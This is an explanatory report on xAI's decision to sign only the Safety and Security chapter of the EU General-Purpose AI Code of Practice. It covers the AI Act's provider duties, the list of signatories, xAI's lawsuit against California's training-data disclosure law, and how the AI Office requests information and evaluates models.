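# xAI's signing of only the safety and security chapter of the EU general-purpose AI Code of Practice

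## The EU rules for general-purpose AI and the three chapters of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers of large AI models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Its three chapters are Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. Nearly all signatories have signed the whole Code. xAI, the American company behind the Grok models, announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter.

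The Code is voluntary, but each chapter sets out a way to meet obligations that are already in the AI Act, and a company that places a model on the EU market has those obligations whether or not it signs. "The Code does not impose obligations," the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote in its questions and answers on the subject. xAI therefore still has all of its transparency and copyright obligations, even though it did not sign the chapters that cover them. It gave up the ready-made way of showing that it meets them and now has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

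### General-purpose models and their providers

Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems and applications. The models behind Grok, ChatGPT and Claude are obvious examples. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

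Generality is hard to measure, so in its guidance on the Act the European Commission uses a rule of thumb based on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model. It treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes about that much compute. The rule has exceptions, since a model above the threshold may be too narrow to count and one below it may be general enough.

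The duties fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. They apply wherever the company is based. Releasing a model through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot app counts as placing it on the market. A business that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, a threshold few will reach. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. xAI's representative is EDSR, which has an address in Tallinn.

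### When the law presumes systemic risk

The Act sets heavier duties for models with "systemic risk". These risks come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

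The "most advanced" models change over time, so the law adds a threshold that is easier to check. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops, but it was unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

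A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than would be expected from its training compute, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission accepts these arguments, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as the number of users and the model's access to tools, which it lists in a separate set of answers.

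Grok's training compute very probably exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reports the company's statement that it trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 processors. If it used only 20,000, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second (a cautious figure for that hardware), they would pass 10^25 in about six days, and companies train frontier models for much longer than that. xAI's signature also suggests that Grok exceeds the threshold, because the safety and security chapter is relevant only to companies whose models carry systemic risk.

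### Which duties fall on whom

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, lists four duties that apply to every provider. Article 55 adds four more for providers of models with systemic risk. The table shows these duties alongside the chapters of the Code.

| Duty | Provision | Who has it | Chapter of the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, for the authorities on request | 53(1)(a) | Every provider | Transparency |
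| Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems | 53(1)(b) | Every provider | Transparency |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs by rightsholders | 53(1)(c) | Every provider | Copyright |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | 53(1)(d) | Every provider | None |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | 55(1)(a) | Systemic risk only | Safety and Security |
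| Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level | 55(1)(b) | Systemic risk only | Safety and Security |
| Track serious incidents and report them | 55(1)(c) | Systemic risk only | Safety and Security |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | 55(1)(d) | Systemic risk only | Safety and Security |

No chapter of the Code covers the public summary of training content, listed in the fourth row. Providers must write it on a template from the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises them, whether or not they signed the Code. xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter therefore doesn't affect whether it must publish a summary.

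A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and architecture public, is exempt from the first two duties in the table. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so xAI could not avoid its documentation duties by publishing the weights of a frontier Grok model.

Under both articles, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is ready. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

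### Who wrote the Code, and what each chapter is for

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. The process began in July 2024 and included three rounds of consultation. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and national governments, who sent over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began to apply.

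The Transparency chapter covers the two documentation duties. It centers on a standard form where the provider records details such as the model's architecture, intended uses, training data and energy consumption. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories keep the form up to date, store it for at least ten years after the model's release, give it to the AI Office on request, and respond within 14 days to requests from companies that build on the model.

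The Copyright chapter sets out specific practices for meeting the duty to have a copyright policy. Signatories' web crawlers must not bypass paywalls, must avoid sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers, and must obey machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not collect from a website. Signatories also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works and give rightsholders a way to submit complaints.

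The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest of the three and applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks, use it to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and send the AI Office a report on each model before putting that model on the market.

In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews reported early criticism of the Code from both industry and lawmakers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, found the Code too prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act. It conceded that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but thought that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that late changes had removed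 elements of public transparency and weakened the rules on risk assessment. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final text, while Parliament had not been consulted. The trade group found the safety measures more acceptable than the copyright provisions, and xAI divided the Code in much the same way three weeks later, when it signed only the safety and security chapter.

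The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, then confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and this endorsement gives a signature its practical value.

### Who signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, listed 21 full signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other fourteen are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI is not among them. In a separate sentence below the list, the Commission adds that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means".

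Meta, the best-known company to refuse, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code and still had not signed a year later, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list of signatories. Among the large American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all three chapters, while Meta signed none. xAI is the only company that the Commission lists for a single chapter.

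### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of models and the chatbot that runs on them. xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, from Musk's private holding company (Asplund, *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*). Grok is trained partly on posts from X and answers users there. xAI signed the safety chapter, but the two companies are easily confused, and Soares names "X" as the signatory.

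In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) places that case under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The case does not concern the Code or the duties of model providers.

xAI's ownership and its name have both changed since it signed. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, a deal covered by Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*. Five months later the company rebranded itself as SpaceXAI, as reported by Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Its regulatory paperwork took a few weeks to catch up. The provider named in the EU filing of 8 July 2026 is still xAI LLC, while the one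 of 12 August gives SpacexAI LLC with a footnote about the former name. The Commission's list of signatories still had "xAI" in September.

xAI had made a similar voluntary commitment on safety before it signed the Code. In May 2024 it was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining which severe risks from its models it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. The EU's safety and security chapter also starts from a written framework, but it requires far more detail and a regulator reads the result. xAI had made no comparable commitments in the areas covered by the other two chapters, transparency and copyright.

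### The timetable, and where the Grok models fall on it

The duties of model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, two days after xAI's announcement, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's main powers: to request information and documents, to obtain access to models for evaluation, to require corrective measures, and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*.

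The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Reports that the EU has postponed the Act refer to its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, which the amendments moved to December 2027 and August 2028.

Asplund dates Grok 3 to February 2025 and Grok 4 to July 2025. Both launches came before the cut-off, so xAI has until August 2027 to bring the models into compliance, provided they reached EU users at or near launch. When xAI chose its chapter in July 2025, its newest model was weeks old, and the duties without a grace period applied only to models it had yet to release.

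Grok 4.5 has no such grace period. xAI launched it on 8 July 2026, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the date it was placed on the EU market. The duties applied from that day, and the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers on 2 August. Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, reached the EU market on 12 August, according to SpaceXAI's updated *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

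## What xAI announced in July 2025 and the reasons it gave

xAI announced its decision in a two-sentence post on X on Thursday 31 July 2025, and it has said very little about it since. The nearest thing to a full argument comes from a lawsuit that xAI filed five months later against a Californian law on training data.

### The days around the announcement

The AI Office invited providers to sign on 17 July, a week after the Code came out. The European Commission wrote in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that the list of signatories would be published on 1 August. Companies can sign at any time, but the Commission asked those with models already on the market to sign before 1 August, so that the AI Office would know who intended to follow the Code when the duties began to apply. xAI announced its choice on 31 July, the last day before that date.

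Meta had already refused to sign the code when xAI made its announcement. According to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said that Microsoft would likely sign. Google had announced the day before xAI did that it would sign.

In its post, xAI wrote that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It granted that the AI Act and the Code had a portion that promotes safety, but called the requirements in the other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". The post contained little else. xAI did not mention the Transparency chapter by name, say outright that it was refusing the other two chapters, or explain how it would meet the duties behind them. Shah reported that Reuters asked xAI outside business hours whether it planned to sign those chapters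 and got no reply. The post was up by 10:18 a.m. in Brussels, 1:18 a.m. in California, when LatestLY published *Elon Musk's xAI Signs EU AI Act's Code of Practice on Safety* (2025), which embeds it.

On 1 August, the Commission named some 26 companies as the first signatories and confirmed that xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. By September 2026, the list was down to 21 full signatories and xAI. Some of the coverage did not make clear that xAI had signed only part of the code. MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) lists xAI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as initial signatories and does not mention the chapters that xAI did not sign.

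Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is hard to reconcile with Meta's refusal to sign and xAI's partial signature.

### What the post claims

xAI said in the post that it supports AI safety, the only claim there that it backed with an action, by signing the safety and security chapter. The claim is also consistent with its earlier formal commitments, since it had signed the Seoul commitments fourteen months before.

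The claim about innovation is much harder to assess, because xAI gave no example of a harmful requirement and no estimate of what one would cost. It dealt with copyright separately, so it most likely meant the Transparency chapter, which includes a documentation form and a 14-day limit for answering companies that build on the model. But xAI was also complaining about the Act, and its "other parts", read literally, include rules the Code doesn't cover, such as those for high-risk systems.

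Google raised more specific concerns in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, warning that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the scope of the Act. These complaints overlap a good deal with xAI's, yet Google signed the whole Code, Meta signed none of it and xAI signed one chapter. A company could evidently dislike the copyright and transparency rules and still accept them, so xAI's stated reasons do not fully explain its decision.

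The word "over-reach" in xAI's copyright complaint could mean two things. xAI may have meant that the Copyright chapter demands more than the Act does, in which case refusing the chapter was sensible, because xAI could then meet the Act's lighter requirement in its own way. Or it may have meant that the Act itself goes too far in regulating how AI companies use protected works, which refusing the chapter does not change. The post's wording fits both readings, and xAI has not said which it intended.

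### Why an unsigned chapter leaves the duty in place

The Act requires a copyright policy, and the Copyright chapter adds specific commitments on how to carry it out, such as obeying robots.txt. By declining the chapter, xAI avoided those commitments but must still have a policy. It can propose another way to handle opt-outs and try to persuade the Commission that it is adequate.

xAI can likewise skip the Code's standard form for transparency, but it must still produce the documentation the Act requires. In its answers on signing, the European Commission describes the consequence of opting out of a chapter as "losing the benefits of facilitating the demonstration of compliance". The duty itself would remain unless the EU's legislators amended the Act or its courts struck the provision down.

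xAI objected to both the Code and the AI Act in the same sentence, but its July 2025 decision to sign only the safety and security chapter fits an objection to the Code much better than an objection to the Act.

### Musk's remarks on intellectual property

About sixteen weeks earlier, Elon Musk had made the best-known remark relevant to the copyright complaint. On 11 April 2025, Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey wrote "Delete all IP law" on X, and Musk replied "I agree" within about an hour (Shibu, 2025, *Jack Dorsey Says Intellectual Property Law Shouldn't Exist, and Elon Musk Agrees*). Someone who wants to abolish copyright would presumably see almost any copyright rule for AI companies as over-reach.

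Musk's two-word reply doesn't carry much weight, though, because he was responding to a slogan and the exchange had nothing to do with the Code, which the Commission had not yet published. xAI also doesn't act as if it wants intellectual property law abolished. In August 2025, the month after it rejected the copyright chapter, it sued a former engineer over trade secrets, which are usually counted as a form of intellectual property. Its case against California also depends on trade secrets.

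Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have published a fuller explanation of the EU decision.

### The lawsuit over California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is a Californian law that took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires any developer that offers a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, to post a "high-level summary" of the training data on its own website. It covers systems released since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must address. Among them are:

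- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- how the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used them.

The law has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

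xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it published a limited disclosure anyway, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. It later told the court that this was a precaution and that the document revealed no trade secrets. On 16 January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law while the case went on.

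#### The trade-secret claim

xAI bases its argument in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) on the premise that a model is only as good as its data. Many developers use the same obvious sources, so xAI argues that the advantage comes from data that rivals lack. In the motion's example, most developers might collect legal rulings from the courts' own websites, while a few also use less obvious sources such as the Government Publishing Office, and their models learn something extra. If those few had to name their sources, everyone else could get the same data.

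xAI makes similar arguments about the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. Rivals who knew the size could estimate what they were missing, and the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thinks most useful. It also describes its efforts to keep all of this secret, including confidentiality agreements, time-limited access for employees and simulated security breaches. These details matter legally because information counts as a trade secret, under both Californian and federal law, only if it is valuable for being unknown and the owner has taken steps to protect it.

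xAI's constitutional argument rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Owning a trade secret largely means being able to exclude others from it. xAI argues that if California forces publication, it destroys the property altogether, and the state offers no payment in return.

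#### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. xAI argues that AB 2013 compels it to speak about its datasets, and that the court should therefore apply "strict scrutiny". Under that test, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail.

xAI also suspects California of trying to influence what its models say, by putting pressure on the data that goes into them. It points to arguments made for the bill about finding bias in training data. And it maintains that the law would fail an easier test too, because consumers care how well a model works and only competitors can use technical details about datasets. As an example of better transparency, xAI offers its own published test results for Grok 4 Fast, which cover political bias and how the model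 responds when asked to give a wrong answer.

This preference for disclosing how a model behaves rather than how it was built resembles xAI's decision to sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU Code. The resemblance is suggestive at most, because xAI wrote the motion half a year after that decision and about a different law, and the chapter requires far more than test results.

xAI's remaining claim is that AB 2013 is too vague. The law does not define "dataset", and the list of topics is open-ended, so a developer cannot know when it has disclosed enough.

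### Why the district court refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026 but accepted that xAI had standing, the right to bring the case. The threat of enforcement was credible because xAI had disclosed a little and plainly wanted to disclose no more, and California had declined to rule out enforcement.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that the trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI wrote mostly about the AI industry in general. It conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique or notably larger or smaller than its rivals', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The motion's legal-data example has the same weakness, since it concerns what some developers might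 do.

Any company in xAI's position faces a difficulty, because it has to describe a secret in order to protect it. The difficulty can be overcome, since xAI's own motion cites a protective order that shields training data in a case against OpenAI, and xAI could presumably ask for similar protection.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they give people information about a product they may be about to use. Commercial speech gets weaker protection, so Bernal applied an intermediate test, known as *Central Hudson*, under which the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a description of the training data. For example, someone might reasonably want to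 know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions.

The language about bias that xAI quoted as evidence of a supposed attempt to influence Grok's opinions came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Bernal found no similar language in the law itself.

Even so, the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free speech claim. More evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, or that California could achieve its aim with a narrower law. But a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success, which xAI had not shown. Bernal found the vagueness claim weaker, pointing out that the law follows "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent trouble.

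Other developers' behavior also weakens the trade-secret claim. Sokhansanj (2026) noted in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries instead of suing, and that both summaries are quite general. If California accepts summaries like those, xAI would have to explain why its own compliance would reveal so much more. Sokhansanj thought the speech claim was more ambitious and better suited to the appeals courts, where a win could endanger many other disclosure rules, including some in finance and public health.

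### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In its opening brief of May 2026 it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", a phrase quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered in July that the law asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. In its reply brief of September, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

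The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argued that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about products circulate. Its support carries some weight because an organisation that exists to defend the First Amendment has no obvious reason to play down a good First Amendment claim.

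The judges heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, since the law's list of topics is open-ended, and it is probably the one on which California's case is weakest.

The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The decision will determine only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional claims open. Meanwhile, the district court has paused its proceedings, and the duty to publish a summary still applies. *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) notes that xAI also sued Colorado over that state's AI Act in April 2026.

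### How far these arguments carry over to the EU

The commercial worry applies almost unchanged in the EU. If the sources of Grok's training data are valuable because rivals don't know them, publishing them under EU law does the same damage as publishing them under California law. In July 2026, while its appeal was pending, xAI published the training-content summary that the AI Act requires for Grok 4.5, so whatever the summary reveals is no longer secret in California either.

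xAI's First and Fifth Amendment arguments don't carry over to the EU, because those amendments don't bind it. xAI would have to base a European case on European law, such as the rights to property and freedom of expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A win in the Ninth Circuit would not change its duties under the AI Act.

Even as a matter of policy, the trade-secret argument applies poorly to the Transparency chapter, which xAI declined to sign. AB 2013 requires publication, whereas most of what the chapter covers is documentation that a provider keeps on file and gives to the AI Office on request. The Act requires the authorities to keep any trade secrets in it confidential. Sokhansanj makes the same distinction among American laws, arguing that rules that send information to a regulator, or let companies redact it, are less exposed to trade-secret claims than rules that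 require publication. Information given to companies building on Grok is an intermediate case, since some of those companies may also be competitors.

xAI's strongest objection to EU transparency rules applies best to the duty to publish a summary of training content. No chapter of the Code covers that duty, so xAI's choice of chapters did not affect it.

xAI's complaint about vagueness is weaker in Europe as well, because the AI Office supplies a template for the summary. So is any complaint about retroactive rules. Sokhansanj thought that AB 2013's reach back to 2022 might help the trade-secret claim, since a developer could have expected confidentiality when it assembled its older datasets. The AI Act also reaches older models, but it gives their providers until August 2027, and xAI released both Grok 3 and Grok 4 after the EU had adopted the law.

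The Californian case provides almost no evidence of xAI's views on copyright rules. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether a dataset contains protected material, but it does not require them to respect opt-outs or have a copyright policy, so xAI had no occasion to argue against such rules. The post of 31 July 2025 is still the only source for its view that the EU's copyright provisions over-reach.

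## How a provider that signed one chapter proves compliance and is checked

xAI has to prove its compliance with the AI Act in two different ways. For safety it can point to the chapter it signed, while for transparency and copyright it must persuade the European Commission that measures of its own choosing are good enough. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal questions three weeks later.

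### What a provider gains by following the Code

Article 53(4) of the Act sets out how a provider can prove it meets the duties that every provider has, and Article 55(2) does the same for the extra duties that come with systemic risk. Their wording is almost identical (European Commission online edition; euaiact.com). Both let a provider rely on an approved code until a harmonised standard, a technical specification for the whole EU, is available. A provider that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

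If a provider complies with a harmonised standard, the Commission must presume that it meets the duties the standard covers, but the Act attaches no such presumption to a code. The Commission could therefore, in principle, find that a provider broke the law while fully following the Code, although that would be awkward to justify after it had confirmed the Code as adequate.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, explain how the Commission intends to treat signatories and providers that did not sign. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

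The European Commission (2025) promises in the guidelines to focus enforcement on whether providers that follow the Code keep to it. This is probably the most valuable benefit, because providers then know in advance what the regulator will look at. The Commission also promises signatories "increased trust", which is harder to value.

For the first year, the European Commission also promised not to accuse signatories of breaking the Act if they failed to carry out every commitment immediately. The benefit was limited because the Commission could not enforce the duties against anyone during that year. The promise lapsed on 2 August 2026.

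xAI can rely on the safety chapter to show compliance under Article 55(2) only if it carries out the chapter's measures after signing.

### Whether a provider may sign by chapter

The Act's rules on proof refer to codes of practice, not to individual chapters. The Act does provide for one kind of partial adherence. The guidelines cite Article 56(7) for the rule that providers without systemic-risk models may choose to take on the safety commitments, which implies that they may leave them out. xAI did the reverse by signing only the chapter meant for a few of the largest developers and declining those meant for all providers.

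Under both the European Commission's guidelines and its answers on signing, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's help in proving compliance only "in that respect", meaning on the subject of that chapter. According to the answers, someone senior enough to bind the company completes the signing form and emails it to the AI Office.

On its page about the Code, the European Commission says that xAI must use alternative means to show that it complies with the transparency and copyright obligations, because it signed only the safety and security chapter. The Commission mentions no other consequence of that choice and attaches no reservation to the safety signature.

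xAI can probably rely on the Code for its safety duties even though it signed only one of the three chapters. Article 55(2) deals only with the systemic-risk duties, and the Safety and Security chapter covers all four of them. Someone could still argue that a company that signs one chapter does not "adhere to an approved code of practice", and so needs alternative means of showing compliance for safety as well. That argument would be stronger against a provider that signed only the Transparency chapter, because it would be following the Code for some of its Article 53 duties and not for others.

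xAI can also change its mind, either by signing the other chapters or by withdrawing its signature, which the Commission allows at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version, so xAI may face the same choice again before long.

### What the Commission expects on the unsigned chapters

Neither Article 53(4) nor Article 55(2) defines "adequate", sets a standard of proof or gives the Commission a deadline for its assessment. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects a provider outside the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. It suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the ones in the Code.

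The Transparency chapter, for example, sets a 14-day limit for answering companies that build on a model. Article 53(1)(b) requires a provider to make information available to those companies but sets no deadline. If a provider outside the Code usually took 30 days, it would record the difference in its gap analysis, then argue that the companies still get a good understanding of the model and the information they need to meet their own duties, which is the purpose of Article 53(1)(b). The Commission might accept that, or might answer that a month is too long for a company about to launch a product.

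The gap analysis gives the Code some influence over companies that rejected it. xAI called the copyright provisions over-reach, but the Commission's suggested method would have it go through that chapter measure by measure and justify each departure. The Commission offers this method only as an example, and a provider outside the Code has to comply with the Act, not with the chapters. Mätzler, a partner in a firm that represents model providers in the EU, has seen the supervision at first hand, but he overstates the law in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* when he writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way".

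The Commission has taken two positions that affect how far xAI can depart from the Code. It maintains that the Code adds nothing to the Act's duties, which makes any gap between xAI's measures and the Code look like a shortfall. But it also accepts that the Code is only one way to comply, so a gap may be harmless. The second position fits the Act better, since Article 53(4) would be pointless if the only adequate alternative to the Code were a copy of it. However, the Commission is the first to assess whether xAI complies, and xAI would have to go to court to overturn that assessment.

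According to the guidelines, providers outside the Code may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The Office will typically want details of changes made to a model over its whole lifetime. This could matter a good deal for xAI, which updates its models often and put Grok 4.6 on the EU market less than a month after Grok 4.5.

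The Commission asks for less from providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Grok 3 and Grok 4. They need not retrain a model, or make it unlearn something, if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering that information would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such case in the copyright policy and the training-content summary.

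All these documents go through EU SEND, a secure platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a web page that accompanies the full guidelines, lists what providers should submit there, including the safety framework and model reports that the signed chapter calls for and reports from non-signatories on how they intend to comply. Because xAI has signed only part of the code, it would presumably file both kinds. Submissions are confidential, so xAI could have filed a full gap analysis without the public knowing.

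If a harmonised standard eventually covers documentation or copyright policies, xAI could follow that standard instead and gain a presumption of conformity, which is a stronger position than the Code's signatories have now.

### What xAI gains and forgoes

The table compares xAI's position on the two sides of its decision.

| | Safety and security (signed) | Transparency and copyright (not signed) |
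| --- | --- | --- |
| How xAI shows compliance | By carrying out the chapter's measures | By its own measures, which the Commission assesses |
| What it sends the AI Office | A safety framework and a report on each model | A report on its measures and why they suffice, for instance a gap analysis |
| What the AI Office concentrates on | Whether xAI keeps to the chapter | Whether xAI's measures satisfy the Act |
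| Further questions | No announced increase | Possibly more requests for information and model access |
| Effect on a fine | The Commission takes the commitments into account | xAI has no Code commitments on these subjects |
| Choice of methods | Limited by the chapter | Open, if the Commission accepts the result |

Signing was most useful to xAI on safety. The Act's four systemic-risk duties are broad, and a company working alone would have little guidance on what counts as adequate "adversarial testing" or mitigation. The safety and security chapter explains both in detail.

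By not signing the Copyright chapter, xAI kept the freedom to choose its own compliance methods, which is useful if it considers the Code's measures too strict. Its reason for refusing the Transparency chapter is less clear, because it avoids little more than the standard form and the 14-day limit, and it has to explain why its own format and timing are good enough.

### Requests for information

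The AI Office's powers apply to signatories too. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any further information it needs to assess compliance. Before sending a request, the AI Office may hold a formal conversation with the provider, called a "structured dialogue". The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work.

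A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what is required, set a time limit and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its EU representative must reply. The provider can have lawyers answer for it, but it remains responsible if what they supply is wrong.

Other companies can help start an inquiry. The European Commission runs a complaints channel for businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model and believe the provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. A company that builds on Grok and can't get adequate documentation from xAI could use it, but must give reasons for its complaint. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has launched a general complaint tool and one for whistleblowers, so people inside a company can complain too.

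### Model evaluations

The AI Office may evaluate a model if written answers are not enough to judge compliance. Article 92 of the AI Act also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after the scientific panel has raised an alert. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board. The AI Office may appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

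xAI could face either kind of evaluation. Its safety signature does not prevent the AI Office from investigating the risks of Grok. And if its account of its copyright measures left the Commission unsure whether they worked, the AI Office could examine the model to find out.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* singles out access to the model, source code included, as the most significant part of this power. The detailed rules go further still. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to:

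- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the state of the system during an interaction, which evaluators may inspect and modify
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The Commission can require a provider to turn off logging that would show the provider what evaluators are doing. This makes sense because a company that could watch a safety test might tune its model to pass.

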